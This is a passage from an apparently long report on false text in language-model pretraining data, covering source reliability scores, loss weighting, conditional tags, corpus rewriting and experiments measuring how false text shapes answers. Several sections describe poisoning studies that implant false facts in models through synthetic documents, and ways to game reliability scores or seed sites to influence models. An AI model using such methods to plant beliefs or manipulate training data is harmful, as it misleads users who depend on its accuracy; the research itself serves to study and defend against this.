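It can be a bad one for popular misconceptions. If each of the 60 myth sentences and 40 true ones in the example corpus comes from a different site with an accuracy of 0.8, and n is 10, every site contributes a factor of 40 and the odds favor the myth by 40²⁰ to 1. Setting n to 1, because there is only one popular wrong answer, reduces the factor to 4, but the odds still favor the myth by about a trillion to one. A trusted starting point can correct this only if it gives low enough scores to the sites that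 repeat the myth. It may not, because a person can believe the brain myth while being right about most other things.

Assuming a single true value also causes errors when facts change over time. A 2012 page that lists Obama as president conflicts with later pages that list someone else, so unless the claim includes a date, the method lowers the older page's score even though it was correct when written.

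### What happens when sites copy one another

The formula multiplies the factors because it treats the sources as independent, but on the web they often aren't. Suppose two sites have looked up the year of Marie Curie's chemistry prize and give 1911. Three other sites give 1921, all copied from the same page, which had the wrong year and has since gone offline.

With A = 0.8 and n = 10, every site contributes a factor of

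10 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 40.

The true year scores 40² = 1,600 and the false year scores 40³ = 64,000, which is 40 times as high. The false year therefore has a probability of 97.5%, and the true year 2.4%.

The next round makes things worse. Suppose each site makes ten claims and its other nine have an average probability of 0.8.

| | The two sites with 1911 | The three sites with 1921 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the start | 0.80 | 0.80 |
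| Factor per site | 40 | 40 |
| Accuracy after one round | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| New factor per site | 26 | 45 |

The odds in favour of the false year rise from 40:1 to about 133:1. The copiers also gain influence over every other fact they mention, while the two careful sites lose influence.

If the developer knew about the copying and counted the three sites as one, the true year would score 1,600 and the false year 40, so the true year would win by 40 to 1. Dong and colleagues cite methods for detecting copying, but in 2015 they considered applying them to billions of sources an open problem. Deduplication doesn't help if three writers paraphrased the same page, or if one person had a language model paraphrase it three times.

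Some developers give a web page more weight if it has been copied more often. *K2-V2* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented language model, describes a corpus in which pages with two to five duplicates in the crawl get a weight of 3, and the weight rises in steps to 10 for pages with more than a thousand. The developers call duplication an indirect indicator of quality and chose the weights partly on the basis of small experiments. People do reproduce useful documents, such as licences and classic texts. But under this rule, a rumour copied by two thousand sites gets ten times the weight of a correction that appears on one page. Keeping every duplicate would make this imbalance much larger, while keeping one copy of everything, as the Olmo pipeline does, would give the rumour and the correction equal weight before any quality score is applied.

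### From a score to a training weight

Once a developer has a reliability score for each source, there are two ways to use it. One is to sample text from reliable sources more often, so that the model sees it several times. The other is to show every text once and multiply its loss by a weight that depends on the source:

L = −∑ w(source) log p(text)

A weight of 0 has the same effect as deleting the text, and a weight of 3 adds as much to the total loss as three copies would. But repeating a text takes more computing time and gives the model more chances to memorise the exact wording, while a weighted loss needs no extra passes over the text and allows fractional weights. Large weights can make training less stable, because a few texts then determine most of the change to the model in a training step.

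Researchers already weight individual examples in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small dataset. *Pre-trained Language Models Return Distinguishable Probability Distributions to Unfaithfully Hallucinated Texts* (2024) compares several schemes for training models to summarise a document or answer from it. One multiplies the loss on each example by a score for how faithful its text is to the document. Another ignores examples with a high loss, on the theory that unsupported material causes it. That would be risky for a pretraining corpus, where true but rarely stated facts also have a high loss. The paper's own scheme rescales the weights to keep the total loss at its usual size, which would also make sense for source weights.

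The example corpus shows how much the choice of weights matters. Suppose 30 of the 40 true sentences and 15 of the 60 myth sentences come from sites that a developer considers reliable. The model then does best by giving the myth a probability equal to its weighted share.

| Weight for reliable sites | Weight for other sites | Share of the myth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 55% |
| 4 | 1 | 45% |
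| 1 | 0 | 33% |

Weights proportional to accuracy, as in the second row, hardly change anything, because a site that is right 90% of the time gets only one and a half times the weight of one that is right 60% of the time. Stronger weights help more. But even if we delete all but the reliable sites, the myth keeps the share it has on those sites, so weighting by source can't remove an error that good sources repeat.

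Reweighting sources is the proposal from Evans and colleagues (2021) that developers have come closest to adopting. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes training Meta's models on two trillion tokens and sampling "the most factual sources" more heavily to try to increase knowledge and reduce hallucinations. *1.5-Pints Technical Report* (2024) describes building a small model's training data by avoiding news, forums and subtitles in favour of sources whose information doesn't go out of date, and by scoring random samples from candidate datasets by hand. Checking the facts in long or complicated samples took too much time, and correctness "could not always be verified".

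### Whether weighting makes models more accurate

Wang and colleagues present the sampling used for Llama 2 as a method that improves factual accuracy, but Touvron and colleagues describe this as an aim rather than a measured effect. Their results allow a rough comparison with the first Llama models. On two sets of general-knowledge questions, the average score rose by about 3 points at three of the model sizes and by 0.3 points at the fourth. But Llama 2 was also trained on more text, with more thorough cleaning and a new mixture of sources, and could handle longer documents. Any of these changes could account for the difference.

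Other evidence is just as indirect. *The Dawn After the Dark* (2024) compared existing models and found that Galactica, which Meta had trained on scientific text, hallucinated less on scientific and general questions. It also credits ordinary web pages with reducing hallucinations in finance, science and education, which suggests that models benefit more from reading about a subject than from the reliability of the sources. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the data, because models trained by different teams differ in too many other ways.

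*Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (2022) found that continuing to train a language model on factual text did not reliably make the model's own writing more accurate. Model size had a clearer effect. The rate of errors involving named people, places and things fell from 64% in the smallest model (126 million parameters) to 33% in the largest (530 billion). The training result is a reason for caution about weighting sources by reliability, but it doesn't rule out the approach, because training on factual text late in the process may differ from weighting sources from the beginning.

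The evidence for graded weights is better when the scores measure quality. Ettinger and colleagues compared their scheme, which repeats the best pages most often, with keeping a fixed top fraction and repeating all of it equally. Their scheme did better at every level of repetition they tried. Reliability scores might therefore also work better as weights than as a cut-off, but the quality scores in that experiment don't measure accuracy.

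A proper test would train several models on the same pages for the same number of tokens. One model would weight all sites equally, one would weight them by reliability, and one would use the reliability weights shuffled randomly among sites, to show how much of any effect comes from unequal weighting itself. The test questions should cover both popular misconceptions and rare facts, since weighting could improve answers on the first and worsen them on the second. Published controlled tests like this are hard to find. It is plausible that reliability weighting makes a language model more truthful, and the arithmetic supports this for errors concentrated on bad sites, but there is no good measurement of the size of the effect.

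### Problems with giving each source one score

A site's accuracy varies from page to page. Lin and colleagues point out that low-rated sites often reprint articles from better ones, such as the Associated Press. If a news agency's report appears on ten sites and the developer deduplicates by keeping only the most recently crawled copy, as Ettinger and colleagues did, that copy may come from the least reliable of the ten, and the report will be weighted as if that site had written it. A single score makes little sense for platforms such as YouTube, Facebook and WordPress, which Lin and colleagues left out of their analysis.

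Dong and colleagues partly deal with this variation by scoring smaller units. Their method can treat one kind of fact on one page as a separate source if there are enough facts, and otherwise merges the page with others from the same site. Since 74% of the pages yielded fewer than five facts, merging is often the only option. A developer could similarly give a cooking site one score for recipes and another for nutrition, but would need more evidence about each site.

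Rare facts are a separate problem because they tend to be on sites that nobody has rated. Giving unrated sites a weight of zero would delete most of the web, including the only accounts of many villages, machines and local events, but giving them full weight would keep whatever people have made up. The method from *Knowledge-Based Trust* doesn't solve this problem. If only one site makes a claim, with A = 0.8 and n = 10, the claim scores 40 and the ten alternatives score 1 each, which gives a probability of 40/50, or 0.8 again. A site whose claims appear nowhere else therefore keeps the accuracy it started with, whether its author is a careful local historian or makes things up. A developer probably can't do better than give such sites a middling weight without checking some claims by hand.

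Ratings of outlets are also open to political dispute, and critics have a reasonable case when a rating mixes accuracy with other qualities. The six sets of ratings that Lin and colleagues compared variously assess trust, reliability, bias, credibility and transparency. A biased outlet can still report accurately, and Lin and colleagues describe the New York Times as sometimes left-leaning but factually correct. A developer who gives partisan sites less weight because of their bias changes which opinions are in the training data, and may not make the data any more accurate. Using only the criteria that concern false claims and corrections would reduce this problem, and publishing the weights would let critics check them. Inferring reliability from database facts avoids asking raters about bias, but a partisan site could earn a high score from facts unrelated to politics, such as football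 results.

Finally, a score that affects what models learn gives people a reason to manipulate it. Some of the signals that Baly and colleagues used, such as a secure connection or a Twitter account, cost almost nothing to acquire. A site can also pad its accuracy with easy truths. If it publishes 95 of them and 5 deliberate falsehoods, its accuracy is 0.95, and each of its claims, including the false ones, gets a factor of 190. Claims from an honest site with an accuracy of 0.8 would get a factor of 40. Dong and colleagues suggest giving trivial facts less weight, which would make padding harder. An operator could also set up several seemingly unrelated sites that repeat the same false claim. Networks of sites built to influence language models already exist.

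Some researchers hope to avoid fixed scores by having the model learn which sources are reliable. A fine-tuned model did this on a small scale in *Taken out of context* (2023).

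## Marking or rewriting doubtful text instead of deleting it

Filters and source weights reduce how much a model learns from false text. A developer can also keep the text and label it, for example with the name of the website it came from or a note that a claim is wrong, or have another model correct it before training. Labels help only if the model learns what they mean, and the corrections have to be right.

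### The case against deletion

If someone asks an assistant how to unlock the other 90% of their brain, a good answer has to identify the myth and explain what is wrong with it. A model whose training data left out the myth might accept the premise, even if it could correctly state that people use the whole brain. It would also be a poor tool for a journalist who wants a summary of a conspiracy site, or for a novelist whose character is wrong about medicine.

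Most of the evidence for this argument comes from the toxicity experiments by Longpre and colleagues and the experiments with 4chan posts. In these, models that had seen less offensive text were worse at recognising it or harder to steer away from it. Comparable experiments with false text are hard to find.

One reply is that pages debunking a myth also state it, so a developer could delete the pages that assert the myth and keep the ones that correct it. This would work for famous myths if the filter could reliably tell the two kinds of page apart. But many false claims have no debunking page. Some of these, such as a wrong date for the Moon landing, aren't worth keeping anyway. The case for keeping false text is strongest for claims that users are likely to repeat, and for fiction, satire and old news, which need a label in any case.

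### How conditional training works

In conditional training, the developer puts a tag before each text and the model learns to predict the text given the tag. The loss is the same sum as in ordinary pretraining, except that every prediction can also depend on the tag:

L = −∑ₜ log p(xₜ | tag, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Developers can leave the tag's tokens out of the training loss, so that the model learns to use tags without learning to write them. After training, they put the tag for good text before every prompt, and the model continues the prompt in the way it learned from text with that tag.

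In the example corpus, reliable sites supply 30 true sentences about the brain and 15 that repeat the myth, while other sites supply 10 true sentences and 45 with the myth. A model that made full use of the tags would give the myth these probabilities:

| Training and use | Probability of the myth |
|---|---|
| No tags | 60% |
| Tags in training, "reliable" in use | 33% |
| Tags in training, "other" in use | 82% |

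Deleting the other sites would also give 33%, but here the model has learned what those sites contain and can answer questions about it. As with source weights, errors on the reliable sites remain.

Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, compared several ways of using human preferences during pretraining. Conditional training, which tags each piece of text according to a score, gave better behaviour and more resistance to adversarial prompts than the alternatives. Using the preferences from the start also tended to work better than adding them only in fine-tuning. The scores covered offensive language, personal data and the style of program code, all of which can be judged from the text itself. A developer who wanted tags for truth would first have to solve the problem of labelling text as true or false, and any mistakes in the labelling would carry over into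 the tags.

### Web addresses as tags in pretraining

Tagging pages with their web addresses takes much less work than labeling them for truth, since a crawl already records an address for every page. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes putting the site's domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, on a line before each document. The model trains on documents in this form for the first 90% of pretraining and on plain documents for the last 10%. Without that last stage, the model does worse on prompts with no address.

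This method doesn't require anyone to rate the sites, because a model can in principle learn from the text which domains' pages agree most often with the rest of the corpus.

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained with full web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match the average score that an ordinary model reached on nine benchmarks after 100 billion. Scores for educational quality and labels for topic and format made no noticeable difference to learning speed. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that fine-grained quality scores could produce a similar speed-up, but coarse ones produced none. Combining a fine-grained score with the address helped early in training but gave no extra benefit by the end.

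A developer using reliability ratings as tags should therefore probably use a detailed scale, or the source's name, instead of just "reliable" and "unreliable". These were real pretraining runs on web text, though with about a sixtieth of the tokens in the Olmo 3 mix. They measured general benchmark performance, so the gains could come from better predictions of subject and format, and don't show that a model trained with addresses repeats fewer myths.

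*Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* used prefixes to make claims complete, not to indicate whether they were true. A sentence like "He was born in Hawaii" is useless as a fact if the model doesn't know who "he" is, so Lee and colleagues put the article's topic before each sentence when they continued training their models. They reported fewer factual errors after combining these prefixes with a loss that concentrated on the later part of each sentence.

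### Can a model learn which source is right?

The most direct tests of this use invented sources and small fine-tuning datasets. One test in *Taken out of context* uses 60 fictitious chatbots. Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, describe every chatbot and always disagree about what it does. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also includes descriptions that name no outlet and agree with one of the two. TechNews's reliability is the share of these descriptions that agree with it. For the other 20 chatbots, the training text contains only the two conflicting reports.

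*Taken out of context* reports how often a fine-tuned GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters then gave TechNews's version for those 20:

| Reliability of TechNews | Answers that match TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

When TechNews was right 75% of the time, the model followed it more than 75% of the time. This can happen if a model always gives its most likely answer, because a model that assigns TechNews's version a probability of 75% will then give that version every time. Similarly, a model that had learned that medical journals are usually right about the brain could state the truth consistently while still assigning the myth some probability.

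The model only had to recall a description. When it also had to behave like the chatbot that the better source described, the early results were inconclusive.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether such a lesson changes how a model learns from later text. They fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages:

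1. The model reads statements that link a made-up name to a famous person, such as "xyz Cleopatra", together with questions and answers about the made-up name. Each statement begins with one of two tags, which are random strings of six letters. With one tag, the statement always agrees with the answers (xyz was a queen). With the other, it never does.
2. The model reads new statements about new names, again with the tags but with no questions or answers.

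After the second stage, the model answered questions about the new names more accurately when the statements about them had carried the reliable tag. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this, so the first stage must have changed how much the model learned from each kind of statement. The effect was small but consistent over 20 repetitions. It first appeared in models with about a billion parameters and grew with model size.

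When the tag was right 95% of the time in the first stage, it could outweigh the evidence. The model relied more on statements tagged good that contradicted the answers than on statements tagged bad that agreed with them. A model trained on a corpus may therefore learn the few errors from a usually reliable site particularly well.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues looked for a mechanism in the network's training updates. After the first stage, training on a statement with the good tag produced an update closer in direction to one that would help the network answer questions about that statement. In the standard set-up, they couldn't tell from the network's activations which tag had come with a given name. So the model probably doesn't retrieve the source when it answers. The source seems to have had its effect earlier, during training on the statement.

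There are reasons not to expect too much from this. The effect appeared reliably only when the statements put the famous person last. In one test, the model learned statements with a new tag better than those with the reliable tag, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues can't explain. They describe their data as toy datasets and warn that common misunderstandings could mislead a model by seeming to confirm one another.

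In a related experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) put a fixed string before useful documents and found that the model then answered questions about those documents better. They counted a document as useful if the corpus contained many documents on the same subject. A web domain could serve as such a string. However, the result shows only that a mark can improve a model's recall of a source, not that the model can distinguish accurate sources from inaccurate ones.

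### Style, agreement and frequency

Most web pages carry no reliability tag, so a model has to rely on other signs. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and gave each two biographies that differed in style and conflicted on birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on both versions, then checked which one the model assigned the higher probability.

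| Comparison | Share of cases in which the first style won |
|---|---|
| Newspaper against novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report against novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper against social media | 60.7% |
| Good spelling against poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper against scientific report | 50.3% |

The model still favoured newspaper style over novel style when the test sentences were written like a novel, so it wasn't just matching their style. A Pythia model of similar size favoured newspapers over social media in 77.3% of cases, and this preference was stronger in larger Pythia models.

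Li and colleagues suggest that the model learned these preferences in pretraining because newspapers agree with the rest of the corpus more often than novels do. To test this, they added neutral biographies that supported one side. When nine out of ten agreed with the version in novel style, the model began to favour novels, even for people with no supporting biographies. When the biographies supported both sides equally, the preference disappeared.

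The same thing happened with invented source names, and with issue numbers of an invented newspaper when low numbers were reliable and high ones were not. The newspaper result suggests that a model could learn to use a text's date to judge which of its statements still hold. However, the label has to come before the text. When the source name came at the end of the biography, the model's internal representations no longer separated the reliable sources from the others. A language model reads from left to right, so a label at the end can't affect how it processes the text before it.

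Like the method in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, a model that relies on agreement with the majority will learn to treat experts as unreliable on subjects where most people are wrong. The experiment also used fine-tuning on synthetic text, and Li and colleagues say the findings may not carry over to real datasets.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found much weaker effects of apparent credibility. They fine-tuned models on thousands of model-written documents that treat a false statement as true, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F. They then revised the documents to mention well-known institutions, invented institutions or none. Changing the institutions made no difference to how well the models learned the false statement. Replacing technical language with everyday language made the models learn it less well on some tests, but repeating the claim clearly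 and keeping the documents consistent with each other mattered far more.

The two results are compatible. Li and colleagues' model had to choose between two versions with equal support, so a small preference for style could determine which one it favored. In the cake experiment, all the new documents agreed. Support is rarely equal on the web, and a respectable style probably can't make a model favor a claim that is greatly outnumbered by competing ones.

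It is also easy to overestimate how much a model favours the truth. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) points out a flaw in the usual test, which compares the correct answer with one false answer at a time. Suppose half the texts give the right answer to a sum, and the other half give ten different wrong answers equally often. A model that merely copies these frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.05. It wins every comparison without preferring the truth at all. The paper proposes measuring

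share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + ∑ P(falseᵢ)),

which would be exactly 0.5 in this case.

The researchers trained models from scratch on mathematics problems with both right and wrong solutions. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters favored the correct solution 59.0% of the time, while models with 3.5 to 26 million parameters did no better than chance on the main corpus. So models can prefer correct answers beyond what their frequency explains, but the preference here was modest. Random errors are also the easy case because they have nothing in common. The brain myth is a single wrong answer that thousands of people give in almost the same words, and the paper says the preference for truth might fail when errors are consistent.

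### The truthful persona

Language models seem to have a general sense of which statements are true. They should not have this if they mostly repeat statements according to how often they appear in the training data. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes an explanation. Authors who tend to be right have other things in common, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model can learn these authors as a group, which Joshi and colleagues call a truthful persona. The model then infers from a prompt whether the text comes from someone in the group, and continues it accordingly.

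One test of this used Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. A simple classifier could use the model's activations at the end of a question, before the model began answering, to predict whether the answer would be true. The classifier's F1 score was about 65%, which is better than guessing but leaves many errors.

They then fine-tuned the model on true answers to some questions from TruthfulQA and tested it on questions about unrelated misconceptions. The table shows the percentage of truthful answers. The last column uses a separate set of misconceptions.

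| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Other misconceptions, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 32% | 54% |
| True answers | 74% | 58% | 59% |
| False answers | 10% | 7% | 31% |
| Ordinary trivia | 24% | 15% | 45% |

Learning that blood type doesn't affect personality gives a model no information about the climate, so the improvement on TruthfulQA must come from something more general than new facts. It may come from a persona, but Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the model may instead have learned the format of the test, where "no" is often the right answer. The last column gives some support to the format explanation, since training on true answers raised the score there by only 5 points, with a margin of error of about 10 points on each figure. The fall after training on false answers is much clearer.

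To connect the persona to training data, the team trained a tiny network from scratch on arithmetic. Each equation began with a token for its author, and each symbol had a true meaning and a false one. For example, a symbol's true meaning might be addition, so 3 and 2 give 5, while unreliable authors used it for subtraction and got 1. In one version of the data, some authors were right at least 80% of the time on every symbol and others at most 20%. In the other, each author was right about some symbols and wrong about others, with little overlap.

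The team then had the network imitate authors on a symbol it had never seen them use. In the first version, it gave the true answer for authors who had been reliable on the other symbols and the false answer for those who hadn't. In the second, there was no clear pattern, and it tended to give the false answer for the most reliable of the tested authors. Its activations contained both the true and the false answer whichever author it was imitating, which suggests that it computed both and then selected one.

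If Joshi and colleagues are right, false text does less damage when it is easy to recognise as coming from unreliable authors. That would be another reason to use tags, since a tag could give truthful authors a shared feature even if their styles differ. But tags would not prevent a model from learning the errors that reliable authors make. In the arithmetic data, reliable authors were right about nearly everything, whereas a careful science teacher may still believe the brain myth, and a model that imitates truthful authors would then repeat it.

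### Training on text marked as false

A note stating that a claim is false gives the model more information than any web address, but the model may still learn the claim and not that it is false.

There is some evidence that models can accept false claims even when the training text is marked. Slocum and colleagues added disclaimers to their documents saying that the contents were false. The disclaimers weakened the models' acceptance of egregious claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, but not of more plausible falsehoods. The group's main experiments also support this. Every false document began with a special tag, while the ordinary web pages mixed in with them did not. The tag and the ordinary pages kept the model from bringing up the false claim in unrelated conversations, but it still asserted the claim when someone asked about the subject, even though no tag appeared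 in the question.

That tag had no meaning, and nothing in the fine-tuning data showed that text with it was wrong. But plain English may not be enough either. In a side experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced their random tags with "is" and "is not". Statements with "is" influenced the model more than those with "is not" when it was asked directly whom a made-up name stood for, but not when it was asked about that person's life, such as which country they had lived in. The model may have linked the two names because they appeared together. The main experiment showed a small sign of the same problem, since training on a statement that was always wrong left the model slightly less accurate than training on no statement.

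In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) ran a much larger experiment with the opposite aim. They wanted a model that would accept any false statement a researcher put in a special tag, so that they could test how it behaves in imaginary situations. They generated about 10,000 false facts, with 200 to 500 documents for each, and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on the documents, each preceded by the false fact it was based on. They also included documents about true facts, so that the tag wouldn't become a sign of falsehood. Finally, they added ordinary questions with no fact in the tag, answered as the original model would answer them.

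When the tag contained a new false fact, the model acted on it without mentioning the tag in 86% of simple tests, up from 9% for the original model. Its scores on general knowledge and mathematics didn't fall after training on a very large amount of fiction presented as fact, and it could still distinguish real places and companies from invented ones such as Hogwarts about as well as before. Models trained in the ordinary way on a single false fact lost much of that ability.

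This suggests that tags can largely confine the effect of false text if each tag states the particular falsehood that follows. The model can then use the tag to predict the document, so training puts less pressure on it to store the falsehood as general knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger also measured how often words like "false" and "wrong" appeared in the model's internal activations as it processed false statements. The confinement wasn't perfect, because these words appeared less often than in the original model even for statements outside the tag. The ordinary questions in the training mix may also have done much to keep the model accurate.

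None of these experiments involved pretraining on true and false text mixed in realistic proportions. They do show that a developer can't assume adding a warning to a false page solves the problem. The label should be specific and come before the text, and the corpus should contain enough evidence for the model to learn what the label means.

### Rewriting the corpus

Rewriting avoids the problem of labels by changing the claims themselves. On 21 June 2025, Elon Musk wrote on X that his company xAI would use its next Grok model "to rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and removing errors, and then train on the result. He complained that models trained on uncorrected data contain too much garbage. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, compared the plan to Orwell's *1984* and accused Musk of wanting to rewrite history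 to suit his own views.

Musk's complaint about the data is reasonable, and developers already have models rephrase web pages to make them clearer or less offensive. Those rewrites are supposed to leave the facts alone, but Musk's plan would have the model change them, which requires judging every claim.

Rewriting a corpus would cost far less than checking every claim in it. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, a model could rewrite 10 trillion tokens for $10 million, compared with the $2 billion estimated earlier for checking a corpus of that size. The main obstacle is that, at this price, the model does not look up evidence. It corrects only what conflicts with its own knowledge, which came from an earlier, uncorrected corpus.

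It will also introduce errors. Let f be the share of claims that are false, r the share of false claims that the model corrects, and c the share of true claims that it spoils. After rewriting, the false share is

f′ = f(1 − r) + (1 − f)c.

Suppose 5% of claims are false (f), and the model corrects 60% of them (r) but makes 1% of the true ones false (c). The false share falls to just under 3%. If only 1% of claims are false, the same model raises the false share to about 1.4%. Rewriting lowers the false share only if r/c, which is 60 here, is greater than (1 − f)/f, which is 19 in the first case and 99 in the second. Developers should therefore be most reluctant to rewrite the parts of the corpus with the fewest false claims.

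Some of these errors will be wrong names and dates, but many will come from lost context. The model might drop "many people think" from a sentence about the brain myth, or remove the date from an old news report. It might also "correct" a medieval text that puts the Earth at the centre of the universe, which would destroy evidence of what people believed at the time.

A single rewriting model also makes the same mistake everywhere. A hundred pages may then agree only because one model edited them all. Anyone who later estimated reliability from agreement would take that model's errors for the consensus, as with copied pages.

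Rewriting in a uniform style would also remove the signs that let a model distinguish careful authors from careless ones, such as the bad spelling and ranting tone of a conspiracy page. If a rewriting model turns that page into encyclopaedic prose but misses its false claims, the next model will be trained on those claims in the style that Li and colleagues found to be favoured. The rewritten page may also pass a quality filter that would have rejected the original, as some pages did in Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's experiment.

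Marcus's objection is about who controls the changes, and it applies to any company that rewrites history or politics in its training data. Outsiders can inspect the list of pages a filter deleted, but they cannot judge the millions of small changes that rewriting makes within pages unless the company publishes the text before and after.

A more cautious developer could keep the original page, let the model change a claim only when it can cite a source, and put the web address and date before the rewritten page. Experts could then compare a random sample of claims with the originals to estimate r and c for each subject. It makes sense to correct an isolated slip, such as 1921 for Curie's chemistry prize, because the list of laureates gives the right year and nobody needs to read the wrong one. For a popular myth or a disputed claim, the developer would do better to keep the author's words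 and put the correction before them.

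## How false training text reaches a model's answers

Deleting, labelling or correcting false training text is worthwhile only if that text changes models' answers. A false answer can also come from a bad guess, the user's prompt, or a web page the assistant has looked up, and cleaning the corpus does little to prevent such answers.

### TruthfulQA and the misconceptions of the web

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) designed *TruthfulQA* to measure imitative falsehoods, which they define as false answers that are likely given the training text. They expected larger models to give more of these answers because larger models predict the training text better.

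*TruthfulQA: Measuring How Models Mimic Human Falsehoods* tests models on 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly. The questions fall into 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. The first batch was tried on the largest GPT-3, and 437 questions remained after those it consistently got right were dropped. Another 380 were written with the benefit of that experience and kept without testing. A person with internet access answered 94% of a sample truthfully. GPT-3 did much worse, and its largest version did worst.

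| Size of GPT-3 (parameters) | Truthful | Informative | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" is truthful. Much of the decline in truthfulness in larger models occurred because they gave fewer uninformative answers like this and mostly gave false ones instead. True but uninformative answers fell from about 23% in the smallest model to 2% in the largest, while answers that were both true and informative became slightly more common.

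The choice of questions also put the largest GPT-3 at a disadvantage, because the first 437 were ones it tended to get wrong. But Lin and colleagues found the same decline, from 44% to 27%, in the GPT-Neo and GPT-J models, which were not used to choose the questions. They also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better on these versions. The form of the questions is therefore unlikely to have caused most of the errors.

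The false answers weren't always exact copies of the training text. GPT-J, for example, repeated the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, but gave the figure as about 20%.

Truthfulness does not always fall as models get larger. In an appendix, Lin and colleagues report that it rose again at the largest sizes in newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. Anthropic's model improved only after it was trained to answer as if it had been given a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Without that training, its truthfulness still fell with size, so size alone had not solved the problem. DeepMind's Gopher was trained on data filtered more heavily for scientific sources, which is consistent with curation helping, but it differed from GPT-3 in many other ways. A prompt that encouraged truthful answers also raised the share of true answers from the largest GPT-3 from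 20% to 58%, mainly because the model gave noncommittal answers more often. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose by only 3 percentage points.

Later models can easily answer many of these questions. *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation* (Han, Jang and colleagues, 2025) used a dataset that includes TruthfulQA questions selected because GPT-4 could answer them easily without help. A high score is now weaker evidence about the training corpus than it was in 2021. The questions and reference answers have been public since then, so a recent model may have been trained on them. Post-training can also teach a model to treat a question as a possible trick, which can help on TruthfulQA because, as Joshi and colleagues noted, "no" is often the right answer.

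### Experiments with known amounts of false text

TruthfulQA can't show how much false text it takes to change an answer, because nobody knows how often each misconception appeared in GPT-3's corpus. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) controlled that amount. They continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on text about 52 well-established facts. Each fact had one false alternative, such as Marseille for the capital of France or 78 for the atomic number of gold. The text came in several styles, from encyclopaedia entries to forum posts.

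| Share of the text giving the false version | Answers giving the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | Over 55%, up to about 64% |

The ranges cover the different model sizes. The paper's abstract reports the 55% figure for shares of 50% and above, but in the detailed results the models reach it only at a 90% share. Typically, 25–35% of answers matched neither version. If we assume 30% and exclude those answers, the false version makes up about 10% of the rest in the first row, 43% in the second and 80–90% in the third. These figures are close to the shares of false text in training, even though the models initially gave the right answers.

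The models' answers about individual facts tended to flip suddenly after long periods without change. When Churina and colleagues asked the models to justify their new answers, models from early in training wrote fluent explanations, for example that helium has four protons (it has two). Later in training, the explanations broke down into repetition, but the models still gave the false answers.

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) asked whether a false fact also affects decisions that depend on it. They trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 false statements for each chosen country. Control models were trained on true statements in the same positions.

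The decision was a guessing game with eight cards, each showing a city, and the goal was to pick the capital. The model answered seven questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?", and a fixed procedure picked the card that best fit the answers. The table shows five of the eight models.

| Model | False capital preferred when asked directly | False capital picked in the game, control | False capital picked in the game, false training | Correct picks, control | Correct picks, false training |
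|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% | 4.9% | 91.4% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 84.2% | 78.9% |

All eight models favoured the false capital in 95.8–100% of cases when tested directly, but in the game they picked it only 1.7–14.4 percentage points more often than the controls did. Part of this gap comes from the game's design. Only four of the seven questions distinguish any given pair of cities, and the false capital can beat the true one only if at least two of those four answers, and usually three, favour it. But even on a single such question, the smallest model answered in favour of the false capital only 42% of the time, compared with 27–29% for the controls. It had learned to complete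 a sentence about France with "Berlin", but this carried over poorly to a question in another form.

The false training lowered Gemma-2-9B's accuracy by 26 points, but the model picked the false capital only 10 points more often, so counting those picks understates the harm. If some of the model's answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the procedure may select a third city. A developer who saw that mistake would have no reason to connect it with the sentence about Berlin.

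### A rumour about bushfires

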